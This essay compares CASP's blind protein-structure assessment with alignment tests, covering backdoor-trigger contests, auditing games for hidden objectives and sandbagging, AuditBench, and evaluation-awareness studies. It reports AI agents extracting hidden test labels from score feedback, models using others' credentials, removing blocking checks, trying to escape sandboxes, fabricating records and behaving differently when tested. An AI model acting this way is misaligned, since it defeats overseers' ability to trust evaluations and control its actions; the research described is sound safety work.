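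Good ideas spread after CASP rounds. DeepMind explained AlphaFold 1 at the 2018 conference, and by 2020 other groups had overtaken it. But the full AlphaFold 1 paper came out before CASP14 began, so the idea would have spread without a conference, perhaps some months later. The two-year cycle may even have slowed this spread, because groups kept their methods secret between rounds.

The clearest case of a method spreading quickly came from shared code. Most of the leading groups in CASP15 built on AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released only the year before. CASP measured the resulting gain in predicting protein complexes, but it could not have made DeepMind release the program.

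### Why DeepMind chose protein structures

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, gives three criteria for a problem that suits AI:

- There is an enormous number of combinations to search.
- There is a clear objective to optimise.
- There is plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

Go meets all three conditions. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, the rules determine who wins, and a program can generate as much data as it needs by playing against itself. For proteins, Hassabis cites Levinthal's estimate of 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a protein and the roughly 170,000 structures in the PDB. He calls CASP the "gold standard benchmark".

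CASP provided an independent check that AlphaFold 2 worked on new proteins, and an audience that would believe the result. It did not create the search problem, the data, or AlphaFold 2's training objective. DeepMind trained the network to reduce frame-aligned point error (FAPE), which it could calculate from PDB structures at any time.

It also gave DeepMind a scale for setting a goal. In his slides, Hassabis gives an average error below 1 ångström as the critical threshold for predictions to be useful to experimentalists. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error in CASP14 met this threshold only when the worst-placed 5 per cent of residues were excluded.

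The lecture came four years after CASP14, so the criteria may be tidier than the reasons Hassabis would have given when he chose the problem. Fortune (2020) describes film footage from 2016, just after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, in which he tells his colleague David Silver that DeepMind can solve protein folding. "I thought we could do that before, but now we definitely can do it," he says. CASP's main scores had been nearly flat for a decade, so recent progress can't have attracted him. The remark suggests that he wanted to work on the problem anyway and that AlphaGo gave him the confidence to start.

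Moult thinks DeepMind wanted a problem on which it could clearly prove success, which would mean the test played a larger role. Both accounts could be right, and neither shows that DeepMind would have ignored proteins without CASP.

Participation in CASP grew several-fold in its first decade, just as progress was slowing, so attracting more participants was not enough.

### The common task method

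CASP resembles a method that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used for speech and language technology. The linguist Mark Liberman calls it the common task method. Competitors work on the same task and train on the same public data, and a referee automatically scores each entry on data they never see.

Liberman traces the method to a crisis in machine translation. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, judged that the field was prone to "glamor and deceit", and his verdict all but ended US funding for decades. Researchers at IBM later made definite progress using Canadian government documents in English and French. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted the common task method for machine translation, and NIST, the US standards agency, prepared the hidden data and did the scoring. Funders could then compare systems by error rate without judging the theories behind them.

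DARPA held its speech tests more often than CASP holds its rounds. The Linguistic Data Consortium has records of benchmark tests in March and October 1987, June 1988, and February and October 1989, about one every eight months.

Liberman draws three lessons from such tests: error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit, progress usually comes from many small improvements, and shared data is crucial. CASP's record fits the lesson about data, but its error rates did not fall steadily. The main scores barely moved for years before 2016. On free-modelling targets, the best group's average GDT_TS then rose from 41 in 2016 to 56 in 2018, so the shortfall from 100 fell by a quarter, from 59 to 44. Another fall of a quarter would have given a score of about 67 in 2020, but the actual median was between 80 and 90.

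The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that fields advance unusually fast when they hold open challenges of this kind, share data, and share code that anyone can rerun. He thinks progress is notably slower in fields with only two of the three.

Protein modellers had a public archive and a regular contest for decades, but many groups did not share their code. Donoho's argument could therefore explain the plateau, and the gain on complexes after the release of AlphaFold 2's code also supports it. The argument doesn't explain AlphaFold 2, which one company developed in private. Donoho also compares fields that differ in many other ways, including funding.

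CASP improves on the common task method by hiding the answers better. In DARPA's tests, the referee already had the answers and kept them from competitors, whereas in CASP the answer is not public when predictors submit their models, and often no laboratory has finished working it out. Each target is also new, so groups can't keep adjusting a program until it does well on the test set. New targets made a difference in the Kaggle RNA contest, where the best program had a large lead over human experts on a leaderboard that gave teams repeated feedback, but no lead on fresh targets.

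Using new proteins in each round makes progress harder to measure. DARPA could keep its task fairly constant, but CASP's analysts have to compare rounds with different proteins, using a difficulty scale that misses part of what makes a protein's structure hard to predict.

### What a score can reward

If a 1 per cent improvement is enough to win, competitors have good reason to tune existing methods and average their outputs. The film-rental company Netflix paid $1 million to the winners of a contest to predict its customers' choices, but never used their algorithm. In CASP5, the main advance came from meta-servers, which only selected among other programs' models.

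A new idea may also score badly at first. AlQuraishi's RGN did poorly in CASP13, although it was already trained to reduce the error in the final structure, as AlphaFold 2 later was. Many laboratories copied AlphaFold 1's method of predicting distances, as anyone looking only at the rankings would have done, while DeepMind moved on to a different design. CASP's scoring lets groups take risks, but a group still can't win with an idea that doesn't work yet.

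Donoho gives a similar example from image recognition. A deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and huge investment in deep learning followed. He believes that more efficient designs could have produced the same improvement, and that one of them might have attracted the investment instead if it had been entered. This is speculation, but a contest does draw attention to whatever wins it, including parts of the design that did not matter.

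### A category built on a false premise

Refinement means moving the atoms of a roughly correct model closer to their true positions. CASP made it a separate category in 2008. Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that the organisers expected methods based on patterns in data to reach a limit. The organisers thought atomic accuracy would then require modelling the physical forces between atoms and searching through nearby shapes, for example by molecular dynamics, which simulates the atoms' movements step by step.

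In CASP14, only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and no method improved much more than half of its targets. None brought a model close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached without separate refinement. The organisers wrote in 2021 that the results suggested their assumption was wrong.

Physics-based refinement may still be possible. The organisers point out that modelling programs had come to include many refinement steps, which left less for a separate program to correct. They also think the existing scoring functions can identify the right shape, but that energy barriers stop a simulation from reaching it in a practical amount of computer time. AlphaFold 2 showed that atomic accuracy doesn't require such simulations, but it didn't rule out that they could achieve it.

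At least one record still stated the premise after CASP14. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024), a grant record, describes models as "seldom competitive with experiment" and lists further progress in refinement among the project's aims. The text mentions the Covid-19 virus, so it probably dates from around 2020, before the CASP14 results were known. The categories that CASP announced for 2026 do not include refinement.

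Contact prediction makes this failure harder to learn from. In 2014 it would have looked less promising than refinement, because it had gone fourteen years without significant improvement while refinement had made substantial progress. An organiser who closed the least successful categories would have dropped contact prediction just before it restarted progress in the field. CASP could measure progress on each part of the problem, but nobody could tell from the scores which part would turn out to matter.

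The category for estimating model accuracy had another weakness. Its best methods typically chose a model about 10 GDT_TS points below the best available, which seemed good enough to be useful. On the Covid-19 proteins, however, the methods disagreed with one another and mostly failed to select AlphaFold's models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that there was "something misleading" about the way CASP had been testing them. Hiding the answers doesn't help if the test conditions differ from those in which people will use the methods.

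### Would ordinary held-out data have been enough?

Most machine-learning researchers test a program on held-out data, which they don't use for training. A protein modeller can do this by training on structures released before a certain date and testing on later ones. This takes fewer resources than CASP and provides thousands of test proteins instead of about a hundred.

For both AlphaFold 2 and Xu's deep contact network, tests on held-out data broadly agreed with CASP's results. DeepMind and Xu could therefore have learned from those tests alone that their methods were good.

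Small gains are harder to establish when developers can use the test answers to choose among versions of a program. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions that are all equally accurate, and chance shifts each version's average score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring version will appear to be about 2.5 points better than it is. During the plateau, real gains were often no larger than that. A CASP group can still try many versions, but it can't use the hidden answers to choose among them.

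The developer also decides which test proteins to use and which results to publish. MetaPSICOV, for example, looked about twice as precise on a retrospective set of CASP11 proteins as on that round's free-modelling targets. If an independent organiser chooses the test proteins in advance, the developer no longer has that choice.

A blind test was therefore most valuable when progress was slow and claims were hard to verify. Almost any honest test would have shown a jump as large as AlphaFold 2's, so CASP's main contribution in 2020 was to get people to believe the result immediately.

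### What the test costs and who pays for it

CASP is cheap to run because other people do most of the work. NIH awarded the Prediction Center $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year. Laboratories have supplied about 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, or roughly 80 per round. If the grant was similar in both years of a round, it came to about $16,000 per target. That doesn't include the far larger cost of measuring the structures.

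For CASP14, 39 experimental groups in 15 countries supplied targets. The overview credits 15 assessors by name, and two more scientists for extra analyses. CASP can offer its suppliers a modest reward, an invitation to co-author papers in the special journal issue. DeepMind (2020) acknowledged its debt to the experimentalists "whose structures enable this kind of rigorous assessment".

This dependence makes the test fragile. In 2020 CASP had to drop a category in which modellers use partial laboratory data, because most laboratories had closed during the pandemic. For CASP17, the organisers say good targets are harder to find now that they want only difficult ones. They also planned shorter deadlines for RNA because laboratories can now obtain some RNA structures quickly.

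CASP nearly ended in 2025. Its grant from the US National Institutes of Health had run out, and the organisers had heard nothing about their request to renew it for about $800,000. The University of California, Davis, was providing emergency support until 8 August, and it told the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end within weeks. Moult said the organisers were "scrambling" to find money from foundations and other countries.

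By the end of July he had told the news outlet STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift, enough to run CASP for about a year. Nobody disclosed the amount. DeepMind was now paying for a competition that tests its own programs, though assessors still see group numbers instead of names.

CASP17 began on 27 April 2026. Twelve months of support from August 2025 would run out before the round's conference in November. The CASP17 website still lists NIGMS as CASP's sponsor. The institute may have renewed its support, or the page may be out of date.

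## Which tests in alignment research come closest to CASP?

Contests to find planted backdoors come closest to CASP. Five features of CASP make its results worth trusting: a hidden right answer, assessors who don't compete, fresh targets in every round, a score that stays comparable over the years, and entry open to anyone. The backdoor contests roughly have all of these except the comparable score, but they test a narrow skill. Other alignment tests cover a wider range of bad behaviour but have fewer of these features.

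In most of these tests, the right answer is a flaw or hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model (a planted behaviour). Other people or programs then try to find it. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

### Contests to find backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Contest organisers choose the trigger, so they know the exact answer.

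In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received language models with planted backdoors and the harmful texts that the triggers produced, and had to work out the triggers. One score, recall, measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones. The other, the reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR), measured how often the proposed triggers produced the harmful text, whether or not they matched the planted ones.

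*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one participant's results. The best run had a REASR of 0.987 but a recall of only 0.167. Random sentences score about 0.14 on recall because short phrases overlap by chance, so this run got about 3 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Three standard methods did worse than guessing. These are not the winners' scores, but *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) also concludes that high recall is much harder to achieve than high REASR.

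Many participants had a REASR close to 1, so the problem would have looked solved if that had been the only score. Comparing their answers with the planted triggers showed that they had mostly found other phrases with the same effect. If a determined search can find a phrase to elicit almost any text, finding one in a suspect model doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

*Competition Report* (2024) describes a second contest, which used five safety-trained models. Each had a planted phrase that made the model answer harmfully when added to any question. Participants submitted one phrase per model, and the organisers tested each one on a private set of questions, using another model to rate the harm. There were 12 valid entries. One entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the phrase "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by an exclamation mark.

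Mitka and the winning team both compared how different models represented each fragment of text internally, and focused their search on the fragments that differed most. An auditor with one suspect model and nothing to compare it with couldn't do this, so the success of both entries depended partly on how the organisers had set up the contest. The ranking also rewarded harmful effects, so an entrant could score well with a phrase that nobody had planted.

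*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes another contest, on models that write code. Participants developed their methods on a model with five known triggers, then applied them to models with tens of secret ones, which is similar to CASP's use of fresh targets. The contest used recall and REASR again, but the models and the task were different from those of 2023, so a higher recall might only mean that the triggers were easier to find.

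### Auditing games

Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew which harmful text to look for, but investigators in an auditing game have to find out what is wrong with a model. In an influential example published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training by means its developers didn't intend), and to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

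This was a blind test, but with only one target. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such games depend on finding available auditors, and that people can't play again once they know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three honest ones. The sandbaggers scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the input contained a password, which proved they had the ability they were hiding. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing the password. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's report.

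The red team also gave the models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed a sandbagger and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 of the five right on average, and one or none about 19 per cent of the time. The blue team clearly failed, but five models are too few to show how often its methods would fail. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about their ten models, including five from a practice game.

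They also found that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the auditing game repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

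The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses about the model's behaviour. Another program checks whether any of the guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. This tool drops the chat format, gives the model the beginnings of many different texts, and shows the agent how the model continues them. Tools that examine the model's internal workings did less well. One that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the model often reported faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

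The averages depend heavily on how the models were trained. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group. A benchmark containing only the easiest group would have made several tools look much more useful than they are.

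AuditBench is therefore good for comparing tools, as long as everyone uses the same agent. It is less secure as a blind test, because the models and the list of behaviours are public and a developer can tune a tool to find those behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their own tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, and their results include those behaviours. Planting a new behaviour is much quicker than determining a new protein structure, so an organiser could keep a fresh set secret for each round.

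### Interpretability benchmarks

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal parts produce its answers. They often look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits. Participants can tune their methods on public data, then submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set.

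For most models nobody knows the true circuit, so the benchmark measures faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is the strength of the preference for the right answer over an alternative, and "empty" means the model with every part disabled. If the full model's preference is 5, the empty model's is 1 and the circuit's is 4, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. One of the benchmark's two main scores measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

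Researchers know the true circuit in one small model, InterpBench, because they trained the model to use it. A method's score on this model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Edge activation patching, which disturbs one connection at a time and measures the effect, scored 0.28. But it was the best method for finding faithful circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, on a task about who receives an object in a sentence.

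Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method did badly in some cases because it is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples. The two results also come from different models. Even so, the results are a reason to be careful about treating faithfulness as a substitute for a known answer.

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open contest, and four teams entered ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Some entries beat the earlier methods, mostly by small margins, and combining several methods worked well. On the GPT-2 sentence task, earlier methods were already within 0.02 or 0.03 of a perfect score, which left little room for improvement. On the same task with another small model, one entry scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best earlier method and 0.72 for random circuits (lower scores are better).

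None of the circuit entries has a reported score on InterpBench, the only model with a known answer. The contest was also less independent than CASP, because several organisers had helped to create the benchmark, as had Yaniv Nikankin, whose team entered one of the strongest methods. Scoring was automatic and used private data, which limits the advantage that helping to create the benchmark could give.

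### Performance gap recovered

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), shows how far the student gets beyond its teacher:

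PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 65 per cent has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

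PGR is based on accuracy against correct labels, but its scale changes with the models. If a stronger student raises the ceiling to 90 per cent, the same accuracy of 65 per cent gives a PGR of only 0.17. A small gap also magnifies noise. When the teacher and the ceiling are 5 points apart, a chance difference of 1 point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.2.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used PGR to test whether AI agents can do alignment research. The models had to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, these scores would mean accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent.

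The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw a score each time. Some extracted the hidden labels by changing the answer to one test question and checking whether the score rose. On a test of 1,000 questions with the gap in the example, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label. Agents also tried many random starting values and kept those that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. CASP avoids this problem because groups get no scores until they have finished submitting.

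Tests on new data are better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but not on coding. The researchers then tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because the predictions they got from the model weren't good enough, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

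### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this work to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training.

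A separate program scored every attempt on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 37.5 per cent. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

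For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted each idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with roughly four human ideas per failure, so luck inflates the agents' result more.

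The geometric mean also put people who had only one try at a disadvantage, because failing to improve on even one benchmark reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

The evidence that the agents' methods work is stronger than the evidence that they beat people. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared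 with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had been trying to raise that score.

Cheating was less common than in the weak-to-strong study. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those 39. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

These benchmarks measure failures that researchers already know how to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes many tasks whose results are hard to check, and that people and agents could miss the same errors in them. Neither PGR nor the ten failures would reveal such errors.

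### Is there a record over several years?

The published results of these tests don't yet form a series like CASP's, with several rounds of methods scored on one scale. Most of the tests date from 2025 or 2026, so there has been little time for that. The interpretability benchmark is best placed to produce such a series, because its private test set stays the same and its leaderboard is still open. But a fixed test gets easier to tune for over time, and early scores on some tasks were already close to perfect.

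BlackboxNLP announced a reproducibility challenge for 2026. Participants choose a published interpretability result and check it against stronger baselines, other models or new data, and the organisers welcome negative findings. This could expose exaggerated claims, as CASP did in 1994, but it won't track progress over time.

| Test | Hidden right answer | Independent assessors | Fresh targets | Score comparable over time | Open to anyone |
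|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Yes | Yes | Yes, every round | Roughly, with a difficulty scale | Yes |
| Backdoor contests | Yes | Organisers, using formulas | Yes, new models in each contest | No, the models and tasks change | Yes |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Yes | No, Anthropic ran it | One model | No | Four teams |
| Sandbagging game | Yes | A referee within the project | New models for the final game | No | One blue team |
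| AuditBench | Hidden from the agent, but public | Automatic scoring | No | Yes, with the same agent | Yes |
| Interpretability benchmark | Known circuit for one model only | Automatic scoring, run by its creators | No, a fixed private test set | Yes, until scores reach the limit | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong study | Yes, but feedback revealed some labels | Automatic scoring, run by the researchers | No | Only with the same models and data | Public code and data |
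| Automated-researcher study | No, benchmark scores stand in for it | Automatic scoring, run by the researchers | No, but one unseen benchmark per failure | Only with the same models and benchmarks | Public code and benchmarks |

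## What stands in the way of a CASP for alignment?

The biggest obstacle is that nobody can yet measure a model's real aims independently, the way a crystallographer can measure a protein's shape without relying on anyone's prediction. Researchers also disagree about what an alignment test should measure. Models often detect that they are being tested. Safety scores may rise simply because models have become more capable. Tests also have to keep up with models that change every few months. Each of these problems has at least a partial solution.

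### What would count as solving alignment?

A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine describes the goal of alignment very broadly, as aligning AI systems with "human preferences, goals and values". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment more narrowly, as how well a system follows its operators' goals. A chatbot that obeys a company's instruction to mislead customers is aligned by the narrower definition but not by the broader one.

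In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines solving the problem for superintelligent systems as avoiding losing control of them while still getting their main benefits. He rejects a weaker target, an AI that can do a single, technologically very demanding task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. He also rejects a stronger one, which requires confidence that a solution will keep working for the most intelligent systems physically possible.

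The choice of definition affects what a test should examine. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists several ways to avoid an AI takeover, including preventing attempts from succeeding. Developers could therefore meet his safety goal with a model that would take over if it could, as long as their safeguards held, but that model would fail a test of its motives alone.

But a test can be useful without a complete definition. CASP scores a protein's final shape even though biologists also want to know how it folds, and alignment researchers can score one behaviour at a time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production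 safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

That result clearly answers a narrow question, but people dispute what it implies about alignment in general. Transformer quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* rejects such broad claims when they are based on numbers from tests of everyday use.

Expert judgement is also hard to turn into an answer key. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that high agreement was difficult to get. It kept only the pairs of proposals that met this standard, which makes scoring possible but leaves out the questions on which experts disagree.

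### Do planted flaws stand in for natural ones?

To test a program that detects deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

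In one example, a model learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or just have picked up a habit of using harsher words for them. Other cases are ambiguous for other reasons. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part, and a prompt intended to make a model lie may instead change what it treats as true.

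*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted flaws because the truth about natural ones is often unknown. Smith and his co-authors consider the approach promising but think it doesn't show whether a model has a motive for misbehaving, because a model that misbehaves when it sees a trigger phrase may be acting by reflex.

Planted flaws can also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on a narrow set of examples shifts its internal state even on unrelated text. Exaggerating that shift is often enough to bring out the planted behaviour.

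*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily a planted habit can be found. The team used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, tools for reading a model's internal state succeeded far more often with some training methods than with others. The habits were often harder to find when the team worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned the habit by imitating another model.

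Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a bias in the opposite direction, because planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model, and that damage can make the flaw harder to read. In a sample of 80 published models, the written reasoning scored only 46.7 per cent on a scale where 100 means indistinguishable from the original model's. Across 19 models with the kinds of habit that Szablewski's team planted, one tool's success correlated at 0.76 with how much general knowledge the model had kept. With biases in both directions, no simple correction can convert a tool's success rate on planted flaws into a rate for natural ones.

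Auditors do find flaws that arise naturally in models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment and fabricating records. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic examined the model's internal state during reckless actions and concluded that the model was aware it was breaking the rules.

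These findings show that current methods can detect some natural flaws, but not what share they detect. An audit that finds four kinds of misbehaviour may have missed many others or none. The decisive experiment would score the same methods on planted flaws and on a complete list of natural ones, which nobody has.

Assessors could compile a partial list of a model's flaws by waiting for them to emerge, an approach similar to that of the protein-function contest CAFA. Auditors could submit sealed reports on a new model, and assessors could compare these with the problems that come to light over the following year. The list would miss flaws that nobody noticed, and a developer who fixed a reported flaw would remove the evidence that the auditor was right.

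### Models that recognise the test

CASP hides the answers from the participants. An alignment test may also have to hide from the model that it is a test, a problem that doesn't arise with proteins. If a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, its score won't predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI published measurements of this recognition in OpenAI's o3 model. In a follow-up for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured it during a part of training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, while in capability tests it stayed at zero. The training included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply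 learned to recognise them from practice.

A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In one of the tests, a model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that stretch of training and release, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

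In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asking them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, but not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted.

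*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within months. Rates of written awareness do not rise with every release, however. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, the rate then rose sharply in GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo concluded that its own tests of Astra were of limited use.

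Researchers disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and others on whether models comply with requests more often when they think they are being observed. The difference was above 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often OpenAI's models acted covertly, but had small effects at most on the answers of open models.

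Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

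Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models passed 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test's purpose, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but the results suggest that a single awareness rate is not enough to correct a score. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly reports that different kinds of awareness go with different rates of refusal.

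Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that newer models may recognise tests that older models took to be real. Models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks developers to let evaluators examine models' internal workings. Methods for doing this must also be checked against known answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides some by training a model to leave a marker when it recognises a test but keep that recognition out of its reasoning.

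### Is a safety score just a capability score?

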